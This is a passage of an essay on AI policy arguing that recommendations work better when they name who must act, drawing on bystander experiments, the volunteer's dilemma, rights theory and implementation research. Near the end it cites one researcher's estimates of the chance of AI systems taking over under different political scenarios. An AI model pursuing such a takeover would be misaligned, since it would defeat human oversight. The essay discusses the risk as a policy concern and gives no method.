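A legal theory offers a better way to hold a coalition together. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) asks how people who disagree deeply about what is right can share a constitution. He answers that they can agree on an abstract phrase, such as "freedom of speech", and leave its meaning open, or agree on a particular practice and leave open the reasons for it. Sunstein considers the abstract phrases crucial to making a constitution, and the agreements on practices crucial to living under one.

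People who disagree about why a practice is needed can still agree on who must carry it out. For example, a group worried that AI systems discriminate against job applicants and a group worried that future systems will escape human control could both support a law that requires developers to let a government institute inspect their models. They would only need to leave open which danger matters more. An agreement on a phrase, such as one in a constitution, does leave the actor open, but legislatures and courts have the job of deciding later what the constitution requires, and an open letter about AI has no such institutions behind it.

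In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy. They wanted researchers concerned with present harms to cooperate with those concerned with more distant, possibly catastrophic ones on policies both could support, such as limits on military AI or measures against AI-generated disinformation. They proposed setting a disagreement aside when it looks hard to resolve soon and both sides want to address an urgent practical problem.

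Stix and Maas's historical examples favour being specific about the goal. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems largely agreed on concrete policy goals and built links with US policymakers and Soviet scientists. Stix and Maas credit these scientists with helping to prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such systems. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and may have lost influence as a result. Stix and Maas discuss both examples only briefly, and they largely assume that a united community has more influence than a divided one.

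Stix and Maas also list ways such an agreement can fail. It may collapse when circumstances change, because nobody discussed its limits. It may cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Or its wording may be too broad to guide anyone. They call this last case a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario", since people stop discussing their differences and get no policy in return.

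They illustrate that last failure with "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which is vague but names a class of actor. Their example of a concrete agreement, "certification scheme for AI products with safety tests X, Y, Z", doesn't say who would run the scheme. An agreement can specify the action without naming the actor, so a coalition has to check for each separately.

### Reports that may not recommend

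Some authors are not allowed to tell anyone what to do. The *International AI Safety Report*, the main scientific assessment of the risks from general-purpose AI, must stay neutral on policy and "will not make policy recommendations", according to the UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures*, which uses the report's original name. More than 100 independent experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. It made no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

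The best argument for this rule is that governments with opposing policies can still accept the same evidence. If the report recommended that legislatures license AI developers, a government opposed to licensing would have a reason to reject the whole document, including the parts about what the systems can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early and may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The report is meant to inform that decision, which governments have to make.

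Readers can still turn the findings into advice. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), which reports on international policy, covered the 2026 edition under the headline *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. IISD wrote that for robust risk management, "the report recommends layering multiple approaches". This recommendation doesn't specify whether the company that trains a model, the business that deploys it or a regulator should add each layer.

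The report's mandate is a good reason for it to name nobody, but that doesn't excuse a think tank or ministry that cites the report. The mandate also means that somebody else has to write the recommendations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) tried to plan for this sort of gap when it advised on a proposed UN scientific panel on AI. It wanted the panel to have political legitimacy and influence on policy as well as scientific credibility, and its design included an advisory council of 40 member states alongside a body of experts. Those states could at least take the findings back to their own governments.

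### When the right actor is unclear

Sometimes the body that should act doesn't exist. *Policymaking in the Pause*, the Future of Life Institute's 2023 policy brief, recommended that governments require third-party audits, regulate access to computing power and establish capable national AI agencies. Those agencies would be natural candidates to oversee the audits and the computing rules, so a country without one may have to create it first.

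When no suitable body exists, an author can address whoever is able to create one. CAIP could not find a suitable office for its licensing scheme, so it asked Congress to create one within the Department of Commerce. The new office would be responsible for the duties in the scheme.

The right actor can also differ by country. Product safety may be the job of a ministry in one country and an independent agency in another, and a report for an international audience can't list every responsible body. It can describe the power required, such as the authority to order a product off the market, and identify who holds it in the countries that matter most. For rules on training frontier models, only a few countries would need to be covered, since most host no frontier developer.

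Uncertainty about who should act is a weaker excuse for leaving the actor out when the author doesn't mention being unsure. An author torn between a regulator and a standards body can name both and explain what would settle the question, such as which of them can legally demand access to a model. A reader at either organization could then supply the answer. If the author names neither, neither reader knows the question is open.

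### What must follow a deliberately vague statement

A vague statement can win attention and show that many people share a concern. Before anyone can act on it, somebody must write a second text asking a particular body to take a particular action. The organizers should decide who will write that text before they publish the first one, as the business school did when it assigned a group to turn "internationalization" into a plan.

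Coalitions are unlikely to produce the second text without such an arrangement. When a reader of "Orphaned Policies" suggested that AI safety groups coordinate better, Green-Lowe replied from experience that sharing information had helped only a little. The groups had different funders, principles and interests, and knowing about each other's work did not lead them to choose one task and work on it together.

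Not everyone who signed the first text needs to sign the second. Signatories who want a law can write to the legislature, and those who distrust regulation can write to the companies' boards. Each request will have fewer names than the original statement, but each recipient will know what the signatories want them to do. The organizers can also mention these plans when they ask for the first signature, so that nobody later objects that they had agreed only to express concern.

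A follow-up text also helps readers tell whether organizers left the actor out by choice or through neglect. Organizers who did it to build a coalition should be able to say who is drafting the follow-up and when it is due. If they can't, they probably haven't worked out who should act either.

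## How responsibility is lost when nobody is named

When a recommendation does not say who must act, each reader has to decide whether to do anything about it. Readers may do nothing because they feel less responsible when others have read it too, because they hope someone else will pay for the work, or because nobody could hold them to account.

### Bystanders

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) tested whether people feel less responsible in a group. New York University students each sat alone in a small room and discussed college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker, who had mentioned being prone to seizures, began to stammer, choke and ask for help. Only the victim's microphone was on, so the student could not find out what anyone else was doing. The researchers timed how long each student took to leave the room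 and report the seizure.

Of the 13 students who thought nobody else was listening, 11 (85 percent) reported the seizure before the victim's voice cut out. Of the 26 who thought one other person was listening, 16 did (62 percent), and of the 13 who thought four others were, 4 did (31 percent).

Darley and Latané reasoned that a listener in a group shares the responsibility and any blame, and can suppose that somebody is already getting help. The students who stayed in their rooms seemed concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané thought they were still undecided about whether to help. If readers of a safety report behave similarly, their silence doesn't show that they disagree with it.

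Later research supports the bystander effect but suggests it is moderate. *Bystander Effect*, by Barleben and O'Mahony, summarizes a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida in which people helped more often when alone in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75 percent of people helped when alone and fewer than 53 percent in groups. *The Bystander-Effect*, by Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that other people's presence reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognize them faster. Readers of a policy report face no immediate danger, even if the report is about a dangerous technology, so they probably resemble the bystanders in the milder experiments.

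People in a group may also fail to act for reasons unrelated to responsibility. They may see others staying calm and conclude that nothing is wrong, or worry about looking foolish. Schwartz and Gottlieb, in *Bystander reactions to a violent theft*, separated these causes by varying whether 72 Israeli students knew how other bystanders had reacted and whether those bystanders would know what the students did. Naming who must act addresses only diffusion of responsibility, so an official named in a report may still conclude that it doesn't matter if every other agency ignores it.

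Feeling less responsible may not change what people do. *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, a Spanish study, asked about 1,560 people to imagine witnessing abuse. They rated a bystander's responsibility slightly lower when there were other witnesses (5.14 instead of 5.45), but were about equally willing to call the police.

### Asking one person

None of those experiments compared a request that named somebody with one that didn't. Moriarty (1975), in *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander*, came closer with staged thefts at Jones Beach, New York. One researcher left a portable radio on a beach blanket and another took it. One in five people nearby intervened if the owner had not spoken to them, according to ABC News' *Re-Creating the 'Beach Blanket Experiment'*. When a neighbour had agreed to watch the owner's things, 19 out of 20 intervened, according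 to Robert Cialdini's book *Influence*. Austin (1979), in *Sex Differences in Bystander Intervention in a Theft*, found in a preliminary test that nobody who hadn't made such a promise would stop a theft.

These differences are large, but the neighbours had agreed to the request as well as being singled out. An agency named in a recommendation has made no such promise, so the beach experiment is better evidence about companies that have publicly committed to testing their models.

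Patrick Markey (2000) tested whether naming someone in a chat room brings help faster, even when that person has not promised to help. A researcher entered 400 chat rooms, each with 2 to 19 other people in it, and asked how to look up a user's profile. Help took longer to arrive in fuller rooms when the request went to the whole room, but the number of people present made almost no difference when the request included one person's screen name. The average wait was about 36 seconds with a name and 52 without. However, Blair, Thompson and Wuensch (2005), in *Electronic Helping Behavior*, point out that Markey did not assign people to rooms at random, so the fuller rooms may have differed in other ways.

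Posing as a student, Greg Barron and Eldad Yechiam (2002) e-mailed 240 people at the Technion, an Israeli university, to ask whether a university had a biology faculty. Some recipients saw only their own address, while others also saw four more. Half of those in the groups did not reply, compared with 36 percent of those addressed alone, according to The Tribune's *E-mail individually for better response* (2002). People addressed alone also gave more helpful answers.

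Blair and colleagues asked 400 graduate students for the web address of the university library, in a message that appeared to go to 1, 2, 15 or 50 people. A second recipient made little difference to the reply rate, which was 38 percent with one recipient and 33 percent with two. The rate fell to 14 percent with 15 recipients and was the same with 50.

In *Prosocial priming and bystander effect in an online context*, Scaffidi Abbate, Misuraca and colleagues (2022) found a similar drop in helping when they asked students in Palermo for lecture slides. Eighteen of the 50 students addressed alone helped, compared with 5 of the 40 who saw 14 other recipients. The gap disappeared when the message also discussed altruism and solidarity. This last result may not hold, because many experiments on this kind of prompting have failed to replicate.

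Group size had no effect in some tests. Lewis and colleagues (2004) asked students to complete an online questionnaire, using the same four group sizes as Blair's team, and response rates did not differ between the groups. A survey needs many answers, so even someone addressed alone may assume that the sender has asked others.

All these figures describe one recipient's chance of helping. The person who needs help wants to know whether anyone will help, and the chance that someone will can rise even as each recipient's chance falls. If n people each help independently with probability p, the probability that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The last column of the table applies this formula to the results.

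| Experiment | People who could help | Each person's chance of helping | Chance that at least one helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darley and Latané, by the end of the seizure | 1 | 85% | 85% |
| | 2 | 62% | 85% |
| | 5 | 31% | 84% |
| Barron and Yechiam | 1 | 64% | 64% |
| | 5 | 50% | 97% |
| Blair and colleagues | 1 | 38% | 38% |
| | 2 | 33% | 55% |
| | 15 | 14% | 90% |
| | 50 | 14% | over 99% |

A student who wrote to 15 people was much more likely to get the web address than one who wrote to a single person. The seizure victim was about equally likely to get help with one, two or five listeners, but help came sooner with one. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had reported the seizure, while nobody in the largest groups had.

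Footage of real conflicts also suggests that crowds often help. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera recordings of 219 street disputes in Lancaster, Amsterdam and Cape Town. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten disputes, and someone was more likely to intervene when more people were present.

When anyone in a crowd can do the job, naming one person isn't always better than asking everyone. But most readers of an AI safety report can't do what it recommends. Any student could look up a library's web address, but only a developer can give testers access to its unreleased model, and only a legislature can pass a law requiring it to do so. If only one reader in 15 can act, the other 14 don't make success more likely, but their presence may make the one capable reader feel less responsible.

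The presence of others may do less harm if everyone knows they can't act. Blair and colleagues cite experiments by Leonard Bickman in which bystanders who could not help did not discourage other people from helping. A recommendation that only one body could carry out may therefore lose little by not naming that body, provided the body knows it is the only one. But when a company, a regulator and a hospital all read "Advanced models must be tested before release", each can believe that another is better placed to act.

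### The volunteer's dilemma

Even people who feel responsible may wait if they can benefit without acting themselves. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Each of N players decides whether to act. Every player gets a benefit b if at least one acts, and nothing if nobody does. Anyone who acts also loses an amount c, which is smaller than b.

Suppose five AI labs would each gain $5 million from a shared database of safety incidents, and any of them could build it for $1 million. Each lab would rather build the database than go without it, but would prefer that another lab build it.

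If nothing distinguishes the labs, the game has a solution in which they all act with the same probability. Let q be the probability that a given player waits. A player who acts gets b − c for certain. A player who waits gets b unless all the other N − 1 players wait too, which is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. Players will leave the choice to chance only if acting and waiting are worth the same to them:

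b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1))

Solving for q gives (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that all N players wait is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

In the example, building the database costs a lab 20 percent of what the database is worth to it (c/b = 0.2). With two labs, each has an 80 percent chance of building it, and there is a 4 percent chance that neither does. With five labs, each lab's chance of building it falls to 33 percent, and the chance that nobody does rises to 13 percent. With ten labs, those chances are 16 percent and 17 percent. The chance that nobody builds it never exceeds 20 percent, however many labs there are. With five labs, it is also more likely than not that two or more will pay for the same work, which wastes money.

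The game has N other equilibria, outcomes in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. In each of these, one player acts and the rest wait, but the labs have no way to tell which of them should act. A recommendation that names Lab A can settle this. If Lab A expects the others to wait, it gains $4 million by building and nothing by waiting, so it builds, and the others can safely wait. This requires no enforcer. Lab A loses nothing on average, because every lab's expected gain was already $4 million when they all left it to chance, and the other four labs now get $5 million each.

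Naming a lab works only if acting is worth the cost to that lab, and naming the wrong one can be worse than naming nobody. If the database were worth only $500,000 to Lab A, Lab A would not spend $1 million on it. If the other four labs didn't know this and the recommendation named nobody, each of them would still build the database with probability 0.33, and there would be a 20 percent chance that nobody built it. If the recommendation named Lab A, the other four might all wait for Lab A, and then nobody would build it.

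Experiments suggest that the formula overstates the risk that nobody in a large group will volunteer. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017), people played the game for money in groups of different sizes. As the theory predicts, individuals volunteered less often in larger groups. But larger groups were less likely to end up without a volunteer, which is the opposite of what the formula predicts and fits the e-mail results.

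Many AI proposals don't fit the volunteer's dilemma. A lab that delays a launch for extra testing may lose customers to rivals that don't, so it may be better off skipping the tests whatever the others do. In that case, there is no equilibrium in which the named lab tests its model. Somebody would have to change the payoffs, for example with a fine for releasing an untested model.

### Claims on nobody in particular

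The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *Towards Justice and Virtue* (1996) and later essays that proclaiming a right to food or health care without allocating the duty to supply it gives people a claim they can't press against anyone. Everyone has a duty not to torture, so when someone is tortured, the torturer has clearly violated that person's right, even where there are no courts. But no one can supply food or health care to everyone. Until an institution gives that job to particular people or bodies, a hungry person can't tell who has failed in their duty.

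Only some AI safety recommendations need to specify who must act. "Nobody may knowingly sell a model that helps people make nerve gas" already applies to every seller. "The public has a right to tested models" needs named parties, because somebody has to design the tests, run them and pay for them.

One reply is that the contrast between the two kinds of right is too sharp. Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that protecting people from assault requires police, courts and taxes, so it also depends on somebody being assigned the work. This makes O'Neill's problem more common, since even the ban on selling dangerous models would need an inspector.

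Joseph Raz offers a stronger objection in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). For Raz, a right is a reason for holding that others have duties, so people can know that a child has a right to education before they know who must provide it. On this view, if nobody has been assigned the duty, that is a reason to assign it and doesn't show that the right is empty.

Amartya Sen argues in *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights* (2004) that anyone who could help has an imperfect obligation, a duty to consider seriously what they can reasonably do. His example is the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, which also prompted Darley and Latané's experiment. Newspapers reported that 38 witnesses had done nothing. Researchers later found this badly exaggerated, but the story still illustrates Sen's distinction between strict and imperfect obligations. The killer broke a strict obligation not to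 attack Genovese, and any neighbours who could have helped but ignored the attack failed in an imperfect one.

Raz and Sen give good reasons for publishing a recommendation before anyone knows who should carry it out. It can be true that somebody ought to test advanced models even if it's unclear who. But neither gives members of the public anyone to complain to. Under Sen's looser duty, the company, the regulator and the hospital could each reply that they had considered the matter and thought one of the others was better placed to act.

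The law has a similar difficulty, since a lawsuit needs a defendant. English and American common law usually impose no duty to rescue a stranger, although a person who starts a rescue may have to carry it out with reasonable care. A statute can impose such a duty without naming individuals, as German law does, for example, by making it a crime to withhold help in an accident when one could help without serious danger to oneself. People can tell whether that law applies to them because they know whether they are there and able to help, but readers of "policymakers should ensure that models are tested" have no comparable way to tell whether they are the ones who must act.

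### Many hands

Naming an organization leaves open who inside it is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Many officials contribute to a government's decisions, so it is hard to say which of them is responsible for the result.

The same can happen in an AI company. Suppose a tester reports a weakness in a model, a manager rates it as minor, and an executive who has seen only the manager's summary approves the launch. If the model then causes harm, the tester can say they reported the problem, the manager can say they did not approve the launch, and the executive can say they did not know.

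Thompson finds two common ways of assigning blame inadequate. Blaming whoever is at the top is simple, but that person may have had no way of knowing about the problem. Blaming the whole organization treats a tester who raised the alarm the same as a manager who dismissed it. Thompson would judge each person by what they contributed, what they knew or should have known, and whether they had a choice. Officials can't excuse themselves by saying somebody else would have done the same. In a 2014 essay, Thompson added that the people who design and oversee an organization's procedures should answer for faults in them.

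Thompson focuses mainly on blame after something has gone wrong, but the prospect of blame also affects what people do beforehand. Darley and Latané gave shared blame as one reason bystanders hold back from helping. A recommendation can counter this by naming an office, as in "The chief executive must approve the test results before each release." But if that office has no power to delay a launch, naming it only determines who will be blamed.

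Schwab and colleagues found that nobody has to combine AI incident reports. Thompson's method, which judges each person's contribution, can't easily deal with this. If a pattern across companies went unnoticed, nobody would be at fault under it except, perhaps, whoever designed the reporting system.

### From people to companies and states

The bystander experiments are a weak guide to how organizations behave. Unlike the students on the intercom, who had minutes to respond and couldn't learn what others were doing, a company has months and can ask the regulator whether it plans to set up a testing scheme.

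An email experiment at a US manufacturer found no sign that responsibility was diffused. LaMastro and McFarland (2011), in *Factors Affecting Email Response Rates in a Corporate Environment*, asked 96 employees to complete a survey about computer services. Of the 32 employees who got the message alone, 26 responded, compared with 22 of 32 in groups of four and 26 of 32 in groups of eight.

The study had so few people that it would have missed a drop of 20 percentage points about half the time. It also used a survey, and Lewis and colleagues had found no effect for that kind of request either. But LaMastro and McFarland suggest a plausible reason why workplaces may differ. The sender was a computer expert whose help the employees might need later. An AI company may likewise answer a regulator it expects to deal with again, no matter how many other companies received the same letter.

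People inside organizations still have to decide whether a recommendation is their concern. An official whose department is one of 40 to receive a report is much like a student on a list of 50 recipients. If the report doesn't mention the department, the official has little reason to spend time on it or pass it to a minister.

The volunteer's dilemma probably applies better to organizations than the bystander experiments do, because companies and ministries routinely compare costs and benefits. But an office's own costs and benefits can differ greatly from the country's. Suppose testing would cost an agency $10 million a year and prevent $100 million of harm to the public. The country would gain, but the agency would have to take the $10 million from its other work. Naming the agency would not remove that obstacle, but funding the tests might.

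Organizations can be warier of making promises than the neighbours on Jones Beach, who took on very little by agreeing to watch a radio. If a company publicly agrees to test its models, customers and regulators can hold it to that promise, so its lawyers may advise it to promise less. They will also notice that a think tank's recommendation creates no legal duty, even if it names the company.

States can refuse duties more easily than companies can, because few outside bodies can compel them. In *The Dark Side of Human Rights* (2005), O'Neill observes that human rights treaties assign duties to the governments that sign them, including governments too weak or unwilling to carry them out. A treaty that required every state to test the frontier models developed on its territory would put most of the work on a few states. If one of them refused, people elsewhere would know which government had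 failed them but might have no court that could order it to act.

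## What still has to happen after an actor is named

An agency may accept a job, receive the money for it and still never finish it. Political scientists, like the health researchers who devised AACTT, call the study of such failures implementation research. Their best-known book on it, Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973; third edition 1984), describes a US jobs programme in which everyone knew who had to act.

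### A jobs programme in Oakland

In 1966 the Economic Development Administration (EDA), part of the US Department of Commerce, promised about $23 million for public works in Oakland, California. Most of the money was for a marine terminal and for an aircraft hangar, which the Port of Oakland would lease to a private airline. The rest was for an industrial park and an access road. The EDA also offered loans to businesses, and it expected the whole programme to create about 3,000 jobs. It wanted many of these to go to unemployed members of minority groups, so it required employers who benefited to submit hiring plans.

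*The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) recounts how almost nothing had happened on the ground after several years, although money was available, local organizations seemed to favour the programme, and there was little open conflict. Pressman and Wildavsky traced the failure to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character". The participants needed many approvals from one another, and then had to keep to what they had agreed.

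According to *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy* (Miernyk, 1977), the EDA set up a special task force for Oakland, but its staff in Washington apparently did not share the task force's sense of urgency. Many of the unemployed lacked the skills for the planned jobs, so the Department of Labor had to help with training. By the end of 1972 the EDA had spent more than $26 million on 53 projects, and Pressman and Wildavsky judged everything except a small health centre a failure.

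Oakland's mayor, John Reading, disagreed in a letter to the *New York Times*, writing that the terminal and industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40 percent of them for minority workers. If he was right, the programme had beaten its target, though late. Miernyk could not settle the dispute because the official employment figures covered five counties rather than Oakland alone. Oakland is therefore better evidence that agreed plans can stall for years than that they produce nothing.

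### Counting the clearance points

Pressman and Wildavsky listed 30 decisions that the public works depended on. Most required several participants to agree, which made 70 clearance points in all. The hangar, for example, required the port and the EDA to agree on the cost, and the airline to accept the lease and produce a hiring plan.

If a measure has n clearance points, and the participant at each one agrees with probability p whatever the others do, it gets through with probability pⁿ. With ten points and a 90 percent chance at each, that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

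| Chance of agreement at each point | Chance of passing 10 points | Chance of passing 70 points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | under 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.06% |
| 95% | 60% | 3% |
| 99% | 90% | 49% |

If these numbers were right, it would be "amazing that federal programs work at all", as the book's subtitle puts it. Many do work, so the calculation must leave something out. The political scientist Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that people who meet a refusal can try again. Suppose a participant who refuses once still has a 90 percent chance of agreeing the second time. The probability of two refusals in a row is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, so the chance of clearing each point rises to 99 percent, and the chance of clearing all ten rises from 35 percent to about 90. For 70 points, one retry at each raises the chance from 0.06 percent to 49 percent, and a second retry raises it to 93 percent.

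Bowen also suggested packaging several clearances together, building a bandwagon in which early agreements make later ones more likely, and cutting back the policy so that it needs fewer agreements. Combining ten clearances into five raises the chance of success from 35 to 59 percent without any retries. With a bandwagon, if the first of ten participants has a 90 percent chance of agreeing and each of the others has a 99 percent chance once those before them have agreed, the measure has an 82 percent chance of success.

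Pressman and Wildavsky's model assumes that each decision is independent of the others, which rules out bandwagons. Assuming independence also makes Bowen's retries look more effective than they are. An AI company that refuses to hand over a model because testing would delay its launch has the same reason to refuse next week. If the chance of agreement at each point is 90 percent on the first request and half of all first refusals are final, repeated requests cannot raise the chance above 95 percent at one point, or above 60 percent for passing ten points. An election can also change several participants' answers at once.

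These percentages are not forecasts. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) found no empirical basis for the probabilities in the original model and concluded that the model fits only one special case of implementation. The paper also suggested that success may require organizations to depend on each other, whereas in the simple model every additional participant makes failure more likely.

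In Oakland, the EDA, the port and the airline all knew what they had to do, so an unnamed actor was at most a minor obstacle. The difficulty was getting agreement from everyone else they needed. A recommendation that "the national AI institute must test every frontier model before release" names an actor but also depends on others. The legislature may have to give the institute the power to test, the finance ministry may have to pay, and the developer has to provide the model. The recommendation mentions none of these three bodies, though each can stop the testing.

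However, implementation researchers rarely see the proposals that fail because they name no actor. In *The Policy Implementation Process*, Van Meter and Van Horn (1975) hold that implementation begins only after a legislature has passed a law and committed funds, or a court has issued a ruling. By that stage somebody has usually assigned the work, and most AI safety recommendations never get that far. The Oakland case shows that naming an actor is not enough, but not how many proposals fail earlier because they named nobody.

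### What a law needs to work

Most of the early American studies examined a single programme and reached very pessimistic conclusions, according to Sabatier (1986), in *Top down and Bottom up Approaches to Implementation*. Later researchers compared programmes to find out why some did better than others. From this work Paul Sabatier and Daniel Mazmanian drew up six conditions for carrying out a law effectively:

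1. The law has clear and consistent objectives.
2. It rests on a sound theory of what causes the problem, and gives officials authority over enough of those causes.
3. It gives the work to a sympathetic agency with enough money, keeps clearance points few, and provides penalties or incentives.
4. The officials in charge are committed and skilful.
5. Legislators, the chief executive and interest groups continue to support it.
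6. Social and economic conditions don't change in ways that undermine its support or its theory.

The people who draft a law can do something about the first three, but the others depend mostly on what happens afterwards. Even a well-funded testing office with clear duties could lose its supporters at the next election.

On this account, an unnamed actor is a serious obstacle, because a law can't give the work to a sympathetic agency without choosing one, and nobody can judge whether the officials are committed without knowing who they are. But naming an agency meets only part of the third condition, and the wrong choice can prevent the fourth from being met. If a bill had given enforcement of the Center for AI Policy's licensing scheme to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which did not want the job, the scheme would have had a reluctant enforcer.

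These conditions work best where one law and one agency dominate. Sabatier acknowledged that the approach is hard to use where many bodies issue directives and none leads. Responsibility for AI policy is often split in this way among developers, standards bodies, safety institutes and several ministries. An author may then have to name a coordinator as well as the bodies that do the work.

### Vague policies and contested ones

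The political scientist Richard Matland argued in 1995 that what a policy needs depends on how ambiguous it is and how much conflict it causes. A policy can be ambiguous about its goals or its means, and Matland counts uncertainty over which organization should do what as ambiguity about means. A missing actor therefore makes a policy more ambiguous, even if its goal is clear. Hill and Hupe's textbook *Implementing Public Policy* reproduces the analysis as a table of four cases. The version below adds invented AI examples.

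| Ambiguity | Conflict | Matland's name for the case | What mainly decides the outcome | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Administrative | Resources | A safety institute must publish its test methods |
| Low | High | Political | Power | A regulator must block a company's launch until the model passes a test |
| High | Low | Experimental | Local conditions and who takes part | AI labs should learn from each other's incidents |
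| High | High | Symbolic | The strength of local coalitions | Dangerous AI research should stop |

Matland's example of the administrative case was the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox, where the goal and the method were clear. His example of the political case was busing children to desegregate American schools, where the instructions could be clear but many parents and local politicians resisted them. The smallpox campaign needed staff, vaccine and money, and busing needed someone with enough power to overcome the resistance, so a missing actor was not the main obstacle in either case.

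Failing to name an actor matters most in the experimental case. If every lab wants an incident database, naming one lab may be enough to start it, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Still, Matland warned against imposing clarity too early on this kind of policy, because people learn by trying different arrangements in different places. Matland's example was Head Start, the US preschool programme, which began before anyone knew which methods worked. A recommendation could therefore name one lab to run a pilot and leave the permanent arrangement open.

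In the symbolic case, naming the actor removes one obstacle but creates another. "Dangerous AI research should stop" can win support from people who disagree about which research is dangerous and who should stop it. If the sentence instead asks Congress to ban training runs above a stated size, AI companies know what to oppose and whom to lobby. The policy is then in the political case, where the outcome depends on power. That may be progress, since nobody could have carried out the vague version, but the specific version can still be defeated.

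Matland built this scheme from other researchers' studies and did not measure how often each kind of policy succeeds. The scheme predicts that naming the actor should help more with measures that most people support than with measures that powerful groups oppose. A comparison of recommendations that name an actor with those that don't would need to examine these two kinds of measure separately.

### The staff who do the work

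Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is about teachers, police officers, social workers and others who deal with the public directly. They have to use judgement because no rule covers every case, and they usually have more cases than time. To cope, they ration their attention, favour the easier cases and develop routines. Lipsky argued that these decisions and routines in effect become the policy, whatever lawmakers intended.

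Lipsky and Richard Weatherley had seen this in Massachusetts, where a 1970s law required schools to have a team of specialists individually assess children who might need special education. The law was clear about who must act, but it created more work than school staff could do properly. Staff limited the number of assessments, prioritized some children, and took shortcuts with meetings and paperwork.

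Suppose testers at a government AI institute have two weeks to examine a model, but their tests would take six. They will probably run the automated tests and drop the slow ones, such as having experts spend days trying to make the model misbehave. The institute can then report truthfully that it tested the model, though it skipped the tests most likely to find something new. The recommendation therefore needs to specify which tests are essential and what happens if the testers can't finish them in time.

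The comparison has limits. Lipsky's workers mostly have power over people who can't go elsewhere for help, while AI testers may depend on the company they are testing for access to its model. Testers may go easy on a company to keep its cooperation, which is a different problem from having too many cases. Discretion can also improve a policy, because an experienced tester may notice a danger that the people who wrote the rules had not thought of.

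### Political will

In 2026 some AI safety advocates argued that the main bottleneck was political will, not research. They meant that the people with the power to reduce the danger had to understand it and care enough to act. If the advocates are right, naming the actor will change little until that actor wants to act.

Known safety measures go unused even when it is fairly clear who could adopt them. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave its highest score, 35 percent, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59 percent. Each company could presumably copy at least some of its rivals' practices without new research. The US government's AI Action Plan endorsed screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could help stop someone from making a dangerous virus, but by mid-2026 the government still did not require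 the screening.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has tried to estimate how much more political will would reduce the risk of AI systems taking over. His "Plan D" is roughly the present situation, with perhaps ten people inside each AI company trying to put safety measures in place. "Plan A" is a strong, enforced international agreement with a slowdown in AI development. Greenblatt first put the chance of takeover at about 45 percent under Plan D and 7 percent under Plan A. He later raised the Plan A figure to about 19 percent and left Plan D unchanged, so the estimated reduction in risk fell from 38 percentage points to 26.

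These are one researcher's judgements, and the size of the revision shows how uncertain they are. They also don't isolate the effect of political will, since much of Plan A's benefit comes from the technical work that a slowdown would allow. But if the later figures are right, raising the chance of moving from Plan D to Plan A by one percentage point would reduce the risk of takeover by about a quarter of a percentage point.

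The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a version of Plan A in detail and is clear about who must act. In its scenario, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. But according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, the authors give the plan, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

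Capacity does not appear to be the main obstacle either. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare to each other, and that the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion. Lack of political will is therefore the most likely explanation for the low odds. But nobody has estimated the odds of the same plan without the two governments named, so the low odds don't show that naming them is useless.

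"The US and China" also stands for a president, a party leadership, legislators, ministries and companies, many of whom could delay a deal. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This resembles Bowen's advice to cut back a policy, because the first step no longer needs China's agreement. Kokotajlo also expects hundreds of officials on each side to stay in constant contact, as American and Soviet staff did during the Second World War, instead of just signing one treaty. That would give each side many chances to ask again after a refusal.

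Political will and a named actor can also multiply each other's effect. As an invented example, suppose a recommendation that names no actor has a 50 percent chance of being taken up by a capable body, and must then pass ten clearance points with a 90 percent chance at each. Under the same independence assumption as before, its overall chance is 17 percent. Naming a body that is sure to take it up doubles that to 35 percent. If greater political will instead raises the chance at each clearance point to 95 percent, the overall chance is 30 percent. Doing both raises it to 60 percent. Evidence that political will matters therefore doesn't show that naming the actor is unimportant.

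### Whether will can form without an addressee

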